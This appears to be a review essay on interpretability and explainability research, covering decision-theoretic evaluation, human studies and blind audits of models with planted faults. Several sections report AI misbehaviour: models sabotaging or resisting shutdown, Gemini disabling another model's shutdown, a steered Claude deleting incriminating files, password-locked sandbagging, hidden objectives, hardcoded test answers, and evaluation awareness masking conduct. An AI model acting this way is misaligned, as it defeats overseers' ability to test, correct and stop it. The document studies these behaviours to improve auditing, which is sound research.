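An experiment that finds no benefit doesn't show whether the explanation was poor or the task left nothing to gain. Guo and colleagues want researchers to work this out before they recruit anyone. In their proposal, which Hullman also set out in her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, they define the task as a decision under uncertainty and give each outcome a payoff. They then calculate the average payoff that an ideal decision-maker would achieve with the available information:

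R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, S) | V] ]

Here V is the information, S is the unknown state of the world, a is an action and u is the payoff. The ideal decision-maker knows exactly how V and S are related and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

In one of their examples, a doctor has to decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy is worth 0.5. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that half of the patients have a shadow on their scan, and that 70% of those patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the others.

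- With no information about individual patients, the best policy is to do no biopsies. A biopsy would be worth only 0.4 on average, because 40% of all patients are ill, so the payoff is 0.5.
- An ideal doctor who sees the scans does a biopsy on every patient with a shadow. Half the patients yield 0.7 and the other half 0.5, for an average of 0.6.
- A real doctor notices only 60% of the shadows, so she does a biopsy on 30% of all patients. Her average is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56.

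The hospital has a model that detects the shadows, but the doctor won't order a biopsy unless she can see the shadow herself. A heatmap that marks the area the model relied on might help her notice 90% of the shadows. She would then order biopsies for 45% of patients, and her average would rise to 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.59.

The gain of 0.03 is three quarters of the most that anyone could have added to the doctor's own judgement, which was 0.04. Guo and colleagues recommend that researchers first check how much an ideal user could gain from the inputs (0.10 in this example), then check how much of that people already achieve without help (0.06), and only then run a randomised trial of the explanation.

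The first check can rule out a task. If 45% of patients with a shadow on the scan and 35% of those without one had the disease, a biopsy would never be worth more than 0.5 on average. The ideal doctor would do no biopsies, whether or not they saw the scan, and no explanation, however faithful, could improve on that.

### Why an ideal user learns nothing new

In the biopsy example, the heatmap doesn't help the ideal doctor because she has already seen every shadow. Guo and colleagues prove that this is true in general. They consider explanations that a fixed procedure computes from the inputs X and the model's prediction Ŷ:

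Z = E(X, Ŷ)

Anyone who knows X and Ŷ can in principle work out Z. Learning Z therefore doesn't change the probability of any state:

P(S | X, Ŷ, Z) = P(S | X, Ŷ)

Adding the explanation Z doesn't change the best action or its expected payoff, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). This result applies to saliency maps, exact SHAP scores and counterfactuals, whatever axioms they satisfy. If an ideal user sees all the model's inputs, even the model's prediction adds nothing, because that user already knows how the inputs relate to the outcome.

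Any benefit must therefore come from a limitation of the real user. She may not see all the inputs, as when a bank tells an applicant only that it has refused her. She may overlook something in a scan, or she may not know which signs indicate the disease. An explanation that helps with one of these limitations may be useless for another, so a theorem about the method can't show that people will benefit without facts about those people.

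This limits what proofs about methods can achieve, but foundations can also be definitions and tests, which Guo's framework supplies. Nanda's team could use the framework to choose proxy tasks, and it would provide much of what Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for.

The proof fits audits of a model less well. An auditor wants to learn something about the model, such as whether its developers trained it on toxic comments. If she sees only inputs and outputs, an explanation computed from the model's internal activations can give her new information, even if she reasons perfectly. The explanation would be redundant only if she also had the weights and could do unlimited calculations. Results about doctors who already have the patient's scan therefore don't automatically apply to researchers who inspect a network.

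The framework also depends on having the right payoffs. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer might approve the loan because of that explanation. If the payoff counts only repayments, the explanation has made the decision worse, although many people would consider the decision better. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover such cases.

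Doshi-Velez and Kim thought explanations were most useful when nobody could specify the problem fully, and those are the cases in which payoffs are hardest to write down. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the potential gain for a range of payoffs and using the lowest result. This helps if the doubt is about how to weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary biopsy, but not if the developers never thought of the consideration that matters.

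### Random heatmaps and a simulated auditor

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw LIME heatmaps that highlighted the words that influenced the classifier, and others saw similar reviews as examples. A third group saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random, which served as a kind of null model.

| What people saw | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
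|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Random highlighting produced most of the gain that the LIME heatmaps did, so much of the improvement probably had nothing to do with what the heatmaps showed about the classifier. People may have trusted the system more when it appeared to give reasons. If the study had compared the heatmaps only with no explanation, the heatmaps would have looked clearly successful. Studies with people should therefore routinely include random explanations as a comparison, just as tests of probes and autoencoders should include random networks.

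In another test, of sparse autoencoders, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. The user saw the most important autoencoder features and had to tell which model was being inspected. An ideal user would get no more information from additional features after the first three. The actual user gained nothing from one feature, 2 percentage points from three and 4 from five, and remained far below the ideal.

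This suggests that the features contained useful information that the user failed to extract, so better training or presentation might help more than a better autoencoder. But the user was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which the researchers had told to judge as a person would. The test shows how the framework could work for an audit, but not how well people would do.

### The comparison that is missing

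The older experiments mostly tested laypeople or data scientists on house prices, incomes and short texts. Participants saw a chart or a few highlighted words and usually had to decide quickly. A researcher who inspects a frontier model can choose her own questions, spend weeks on them, and check an explanation by changing the model's activations. She may still trust a neat chart too much, but experiments with laypeople give little indication of how often.

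None of these experiments compares a method formally justified for a particular question with an ad-hoc method on the same model and task. This is an even larger gap for deciding whether theory or methods should come first, since without that comparison nobody can tell whether people fail because the methods lack foundations or because explanations of any kind are hard to use.

The clinic whose model subtracts the effect of age from a patient's blood pressure would be a good setting, because SHAP gives age a large negative score there and the Pattern technique gives it none, as the definition of Haufe and colleagues requires. Experimenters could randomly assign doctors to four groups, who would see:

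- the model's prediction and its confidence
- the same, with random scores
- the same, with SHAP scores
- the same, with Pattern scores.

The doctors would judge whether the disease is milder in older patients, and decide on treatment in cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. The theory predicts that the SHAP group will draw more false conclusions about age. For a fair test of SHAP, the experimenters should also ask how the output would change if someone entered the wrong age, since the correct answer for this model can be read from SHAP's scores.

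If the Pattern group did clearly better on the medical questions, that would be direct evidence that a more careful definition had helped people. If both groups did about as well as people given random scores, neither the axioms nor the newer definition would have captured what doctors need.

Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose doctors' accuracy, the share of cases each gets right, has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups, the experimenters would need about 175 doctors in each of the four groups, or 700 in total. Laypeople are much easier to recruit, which helps explain why so many existing results are about them.

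## Audits of real models and of models with planted faults

Researchers who audit a language model can inspect it far more closely than a doctor can inspect a model that shows only a risk score. Some audits examine real models whose faults nobody knows in advance. In others, one team plants a fault in a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Both kinds of audit provide the evidence closest to safety decisions, and the planted faults let researchers compare methods fairly.

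### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested whether the model would do harm given a motive and an opportunity. In one scenario, a compliance scan is about to expose the model's misconduct at a company, and a maintenance window lets it delete the files without leaving a record. The model took no harmful action in any of 100 such scenarios, but in more than 80% of its answers it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes how researchers investigated whether the good conduct depended on this awareness.

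The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of the network, then compared an early version of the model with the final one. In the test scenarios, some of the features whose activity had grown most seemed to respond to fake content, fiction or machine-generated text. The researchers reran the scenarios while subtracting these and other directions from the model's activations. They used ten autoencoder features and four directions derived from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

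| Model | Harmful actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with random autoencoder items subtracted | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with most of the awareness directions subtracted | 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with the most effective directions subtracted | 8–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, unaltered | about 11% |

The random items served as a null comparison at the same strength as the chosen autoencoder items, so the harmful actions were not just the effect of any large disturbance. The researchers couldn't rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, though the paired prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct. The 8–9% rate is also imprecise. With 8 harmful actions in 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 15%, so the difference from Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance.

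Nanda's team presents the audit as a case of interpretability researchers repairing a broken test. The system card supports the more modest claim that the tests overstated the model's good conduct in some situations, but that awareness of being tested didn't account for all of its improvement over Sonnet 4. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, subtracting the directions raised the rate of harmful actions from zero to a few per cent at most, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

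Researchers could suspect a problem without looking inside the model. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested it, couldn't rule out that awareness of the tests partly explained its low rate of deception, Fortune (2025) reported. The steering added evidence of cause and a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It also revealed a case that researchers would have missed by just discarding the answers that mention a test. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the unaltered model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when researchers subtracted one of the directions.

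The audit is good evidence for the pragmatic approach, because the researchers had no agreed definition of evaluation awareness and set the steering strength by trial and error. It is weaker evidence for autoencoders. In a second experiment with longer conversations, at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and one of those directions came from a single pair of sentences.

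### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The DeepMind team's best-known investigation used even simpler methods. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In Palisade's experiment, a model works through a series of maths problems and is told partway through that requesting the next one will shut it down. If it allows the shutdown, it can't submit its answers.

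For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning the model wrote before each action. When the model had been warned about the shutdown but didn't comply at once, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers suspected that the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority, so they changed them and ran each version 1,000 times.

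| Instructions to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with a warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 93% figure counts every run in which the model did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem, even if it only looked briefly at the files, so it isn't the rate of sabotage. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the perfect scores don't rule out resistance.

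The team's explanation led to a prediction that could have failed, which is the requirement Srinivas stresses most. The same clarified instructions also worked on two OpenAI models. But Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, even when the DeepMind team tried them in its version of the experiment. Palisade's published study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It also found that clearer instructions mattered, but that models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow a shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

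A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following the very reasoning people worry about, since staying switched on helps with almost any task. The commenter added that an explicit instruction may override that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the model was trying to finish this particular task, which explains the results, so the experiment gives little evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

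They agreed about most of what the model did, but not about whether it counted as the dangerous behaviour. Defining self-preservation before the experiment would have made the result easier to interpret. This is a small point in favour of foundations, though the case otherwise supports quick empirical work.

The explanation may also apply only to this kind of experiment. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, after friendly interactions with that model. Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Protecting another model differs from self-protection, but conflicting instructions are a less obvious explanation here.

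### What these cases leave open

Neither investigation had a control group. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the random directions were a control only for the steering experiment. To find out what the internal methods contributed to the audit as a whole, Anthropic would have needed a second team with the same time but no access to activations. That team might have found the same problem by rewriting the scenarios to look more realistic.

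Both companies were also studying their own models. Anthropic reported an unflattering result, which makes its report more credible, while DeepMind reached a more reassuring conclusion than Palisade had. Each company chose what to investigate and publish. Audits that find nothing are less interesting to publish, so these methods probably succeed less often than the published cases suggest.

A reader also can't tell how much the steering influenced the release. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely among the most trustworthy models yet released, but it based that judgment on all its tests together. The system card recommends internal audits as a standard part of testing before release, but one case without a comparison is weak evidence for that recommendation.

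Most importantly, nobody knows the full list of faults in a real model, so when an audit finds one fault, we can't tell whether it missed others.

### Blind searches for a planted fault

Planting a fault solves this problem because the people who planted it know the right answer. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective, with techniques that included sparse autoencoders. This showed that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in four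 attempts runs from about 19% to 99%.

Every team in that game knew there was something to find. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, with Marks as a co-author, set a harder problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

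The auditors, or "blue team", first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, partly because the odd habits looked suspicious. The probes correctly detected deception in one model, but the double negatives also triggered them.

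In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the harmless ones, so improvement wasn't proof of deception. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Anyone who only wants to remove the underperformance could use this method without understanding how the model produces it.

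This is a useful warning about games in which every model has a fault, since an auditor who accused every model would look perfect. But Taylor and colleagues say their own game, with one team of auditors and ten models including a practice round, is too small to estimate success rates.

### AuditBench and the value of internal tools

Later benchmarks replaced human auditors with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the model not to confess, producing 56 models.

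The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool in each audit. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with every tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing ordinary text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
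| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor, so the best tools needed no access to activations. The largest improvement came from using simple tools more thoroughly.

The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one of the four kinds of model, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words, gave little benefit on any kind of model.

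Autoencoders did help in individual cases. One model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and in 15 of 16 with each of two chat-based tools. Someone who published only the first two results would seem to have strong evidence for autoencoders.

A tool can also produce the right clue without helping the auditor. One planted behaviour was to write programs that just returned the answers a test expected. The autoencoder showed items about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between the information in autoencoder features and what a language model did with it. A more capable auditor might get better scores with internal tools, so the scores measure the tool and the auditor together.

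The benchmark has no harmless models, so it can't measure how often auditors falsely accuse one. It also gives auditors ten guesses, with no penalty if nine are wrong.

### Pando and models that misstate their reasons

The shutdown investigation depended on Gemini's written reasoning. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's stated reasons are missing or false. They trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to give their true reasons, some to give reasons from a different rule, and some to give none.

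An AI auditor saw a model's decisions in ten random cases and sometimes also the output of one tool. It then wrote a rule, which another AI model used to predict the decisions in 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
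| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons was the best method when those reasons were true and the worst when they were false. The gradient-based methods helped in all three situations, but only by about 3 to 6 percentage points. The other internal methods made no reliable difference.

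To examine why, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores on a subset of the models. Whether the hidden rule used a fact accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only about 2% for the logit lens, whose scores mostly reflected which fact was being measured. Like a probe, the logit lens could show that a model had encoded a car's colour without showing whether colour affected the decision.

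The paper also compared the gradient and autoencoder methods with a simple program that had no access to the model's activations. The program listed possible rules of the right form, kept those that fitted the ten decisions and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three situations. When the stated reasons were false, it did as well as the best internal method, so knowing the form of the answer was about as useful as seeing inside the network. This supports the demand in *Dead Salmons* that researchers declare in advance which explanations are admissible, though nobody can give an auditor of a real model such a list.

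Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which fail on such simple models are unlikely to succeed on real ones. This is plausible but not certain, because the test used one model with 2 billion parameters, and the auditors couldn't choose which cases to see. An auditor who could choose might test one fact at a time, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

### How the fault was planted

All these scores depend on how the researchers planted the faults. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If a tool's score measures how well researchers can read a quirk, it should then be similar for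 all seven methods.

The researchers tested four tools, including the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a 2026 refinement of the logit lens by Gurnee and colleagues that corrects for how representations change between layers. Scores varied widely, and which training method made a quirk easiest to detect depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. In the most realistic method, the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, and these models were often harder to read. Models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still.

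*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similar variation for planted medical biases. Auditors found racial bias most often and age bias least often. A benchmark with only one bias and one training method could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well a tool works.

### A trial of theory first against methods first

None of these studies compares tools from the two orders of work. A trial could do so by combining their best features:

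1. One team plants faults in some models, using several training methods, and leaves others without a fault. The faultless models get harmless odd habits, as in the sandbagging game.
2. Auditors who don't know which models have faults are randomly assigned to three groups. One group gets theory-first tools and another gets method-first tools. The third gets only chat-based tools, with a helper model to write prompts.
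3. Every group has the same hours, computing budget and training. Each auditor names at most one fault and may answer that there is none.
4. A referee who doesn't know which tools an auditor used decides whether the answer is right.
5. The trial is repeated on a new architecture, with only a short time to adapt the tools.

The fifth step tests whether the tools' advantage lasts. If understanding carries over to different systems, as Gao hopes, theory-first tools should lose less of their advantage in the second round, even if they do worse in the first.

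Suppose that one group finds 70% of the planted faults and another finds 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

audits of models with faults. Here 0.6 is the average of the two success rates. If a third of the models have no fault, each group needs about 140 audits in total, or 420 for the three groups. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models, which is 48 hours per model. At that rate, one round would take about 20,000 person-hours, or roughly eleven years of one person's work. To detect a smaller difference, such as 55% against 50%, each group would need about 1,565 audits of models with faults.

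AI auditors would be much cheaper than human auditors, but repeated audits of the same model are not independent. AuditBench has 896 audits for each tool, 16 for each of 56 models. If the correlation between audits of the same model were 0.5, these would give only as much information as about 896 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 105 independent audits. The trial therefore needs many different models and faults more than it needs many repetitions. It should also include some human auditors to check whether the AI auditors miss clues that a person would use.

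Comparing durability takes a larger trial. Each group would need roughly 190 audits of faulty models per round to detect that one group's success rate falls by 20 percentage points more than another's between rounds.

Deciding which tools belong in which group is harder. Sparse autoencoders and SHAP both started from theory, but critics cite both as methods that lack proper foundations. Sorting existing tools would also favor whichever approach had received more money and time.

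A better trial would randomise how teams develop their tools. Teams of similar ability would get the same budget to build an auditing tool. Half would have to write down a definition, a claim that could fail and a test before they built anything, while the others could start building at once. This is closer to the actual dispute, but with only one team in each group, the result would mostly reflect which team was better. If success rates varied between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a 20-point difference between the groups would take about nine teams in each, even with unlimited audits of every tool.

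### What the trial would miss

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. Szablewski's results support this concern. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted faults could also be harder to find, since a red team trains its models specifically to fool auditors, and accidental faults may be less well hidden. Planting faults with many training methods would show how much the audit results depend on the method, but not which method produces faults most like natural ones.

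*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. It tests explanations of natural behaviour with counterfactual experiments. A tool scores well if an AI agent makes better predictions with it than without it, and researchers can check these predictions without knowing everything that is wrong with the model. A trial with planted faults could add this as a second measure. If the two measures ranked the tools differently, the ranking on planted faults would be a poor guide to real audits.

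Predictions of this kind concern behaviour that researchers can produce today, so they wouldn't show whether a tool could expose a model that behaves well in every test and waits to misbehave in a situation nobody has tried. A theory that needs fifteen years to produce a good tool would also score poorly in the trial, because the teams would have to finish within the funded period.

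## Arguments from the history of science and from the time available

Some research pays off too slowly to be tested in a trial, so people who argue about it draw on the history of other sciences and on guesses about how soon AI systems will become far more capable.

### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi told a large machine-learning conference that its field had become alchemy. He was accepting an award that he and Ben Recht had received for an older paper. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly. Synced (2017) quotes his wish for a society whose systems rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". In Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he credited alchemists with metallurgy, dyes and glass-making, but said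 they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure diseases with leeches.

Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, because engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and he said the telescope, aeroplane, radio and computer also came before their theories. He thought this order was natural, since theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He wrote that blaming the field for lacking a theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, the engineer who analysed heat engines decades after Watt built his.

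LeCun also said that insisting on theory led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods that came with proofs, despite ample evidence that neural networks worked. Nobody could guarantee that training a network would reach a good solution, because the error can have many separate low points and training may stop at a poor one. LeCun had worked on neural networks himself, so he isn't a neutral witness. But explainability research could easily make the same mistake if it supported only methods with proofs.

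The two men disagreed less than the exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help, and asked for simple experiments and theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, and that they didn't want to slow innovation. Their example was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's activations during training. They admired how well it worked, but nobody understood why. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes how researchers later repeated a doubtful explanation of it as fact.

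After the alchemy speech, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones mattered, and run basic sanity tests on its results. Random-weight tests of explanation methods are experiments of this kind, and a pragmatist has no reason to object to them. The speech is therefore a better argument for agreed tests than for a theory of how networks compute.

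### What theory has contributed since

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are very optimistic about theory, but they say practitioners still make little use of it in their daily work. Their best example of a practical success concerns the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and searching for it on the large one takes a lot of compute.

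Theorists wrote such settings as a constant multiplied by a power of the network's width:

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

They then asked which exponents c would keep training stable and useful as the width grew without limit. With some of these exponents, the network's internal features stayed frozen during training, and with the others they kept developing. With the exponents that let features develop, the best η₀ hardly changes with width, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The theory describes networks of unlimited width and doesn't fully explain why the technique works so well at ordinary widths.

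In this case the theory came after the methods, as LeCun would expect, and then improved them, as Rahimi hoped. It helped that theorists could check their predictions against the model's error, which everyone already measured. Simon and colleagues want to help interpretability in a similar way, by working out when its assumptions hold, such as that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. But they describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and list a formal definition of "features" as an open problem.

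### Whether explainability has a measure of progress

The historical argument depends on people being able to tell whether an invention works. A mine owner could compare two steam engines by how much water each raised with the same amount of coal, without knowing what heat was. Moshkovitz and colleagues, arguing for foundations, reply that explainability has no clear empirical signal of progress, whereas in deep learning predictions became measurably more accurate and researchers converged on benchmarks. They expect further ad-hoc methods to add to the confusion. Srinivas isn't sure whether explainability tools let anyone do something new that would be hard to do without them.

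Rahimi's leeches are a better analogy than the steam engine for a method without such a signal. A doctor who saw patients recover after bleeding couldn't know whether they would have recovered anyway. The doctor needed a fair comparison with untreated patients, which doesn't require a theory of disease. The 2018 blog post on the dispute instead likens cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman to alchemy. The designer of a cipher may never find out that someone has broken it, so apparent success is poor evidence of security. A precise definition helps more here, because it specifies what an attacker can do and what counts as a break. Explanations can have either problem. Experiments can show whether a heatmap helps doctors, but a claim to have found a model's hidden aims needs a definition of what would refute it.

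A third objection to LeCun's analogy is less convincing. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes a critic named Gilbert, who says that earlier engineers understood the underlying mechanisms because they built on natural science. That is true of engineers who build modern dams, but the builders of early steam engines had no correct theory of heat.

Research on benchmarks shows more precisely what signal deep learning had. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models' accuracy doesn't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that their rankings often do. Researchers took the main image classifiers of the ImageNet period and trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately messy collection of web images that matched ImageNet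 only in size. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. A researcher who chose the most accurate model on ImageNet could therefore expect it to be the most accurate on other datasets too.

Task contests and blind audits have supplied part of such a signal. Several found that sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler tools, and the result was consistent enough that a large team changed its plans. But rankings often changed with the task. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, and auditing tools could expose some planted faults but not others, depending on how researchers had planted them. Different jobs may need different tools, so the field may need several benchmarks instead of a single one like ImageNet. The reply by Moshkovitz and colleagues is now too strong for tools that inspect language models, but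 it still holds for explanations meant to help doctors or loan officers, where experiments have rarely shown a reliable benefit over simpler information.

### What psychology changed after failed replications

Psychology may be a closer precedent than the steam engine, because psychologists also published many convincing results that others had not checked. The New York Times (2026) recounts that in the early 2010s, Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated the work in 100 psychology papers and matched the original results only 39% of the time. When Nosek and a group of cancer biologists repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, fewer than half held up.

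*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* describes two kinds of reform that followed. Some researchers rechecked old findings, although replications are still a small share of published work. Others changed how they did new studies. Many now preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Some journals offer registered reports, for which they review the plan and, before anyone knows the result, agree to publish the study.

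There is some evidence that these reforms reduce selective reporting. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* cites research in which the number of reported null results rose when journals or research bodies required preregistration, as one would expect if researchers had previously left such results out. However, many preregistrations are too vague for readers to check whether the researchers followed them. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* adds that the reforms paid less attention to statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Studies in psychology have long been too small, and preregistration does not by itself make them larger.

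It is harder to say whether the reforms have made findings more reliable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the broadest estimates so far across the social sciences, from a project with 865 researchers that tried to repeat 274 claims from 164 papers. By its main measure, 49% of the papers replicated, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 55%. But the papers date from 2009 to 2018, so many appeared before the reforms had spread, and the result is a baseline for later comparisons. Although it is higher than 39%, that isn't evidence of improvement, because the project covered many more fields.

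The researchers also judged success in thirteen ways, which gave estimates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Like "faithfulness", "replication" has no single agreed test. Psychologists could still discover that they had a serious problem, but they can't say exactly how serious without choosing a definition.

In brain imaging, a stricter statistical threshold guards against chance findings like those in the dead-salmon study, but it can't remove a systematic error, such as one caused by one group of patients moving more in the scanner than another. The social-science project doesn't show whether brain imaging findings have become more reliable.

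### Whether the reforms suit explainability

A researcher who tries four attribution methods with five baselines each can choose among 20 explanations and publish the one that looks right. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) calls this kind of selection explanation hacking, compares it to the selective analysis that psychologists call p-hacking, and recommends preregistration. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a prominent place to publish criticism of earlier papers, a counterpart to psychology's rechecking of old results.

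Recht, who shared the 2017 award with Rahimi, thinks machine learning should largely ignore such statistical reforms. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he argues that nothing would ever have been built if researchers had followed the advice of classical statistics, and that warnings about p-hacking are "wildly overstated". He credits progress to open data, code that anyone can rerun, and competitive testing. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility" and describes it as a profound change in how research works. The only new requirement Recht wants is more openness. In his view, a reader doesn't need 90 pages of proofs and robustness checks if anyone can run a program and see whether it works.

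This argument is strong for classifiers, because running one on new images shows how often it is right, but it is weaker for explanations. Anyone can download an attribution method and get the same heatmap as its inventor without learning whether the heatmap is correct. Recht's remedy would also be hard to apply to the audits of Claude and Gemini, since outsiders can't inspect the models' activations or repeat the internal experiments. Recht himself complains that research on proprietary models teaches outsiders little.

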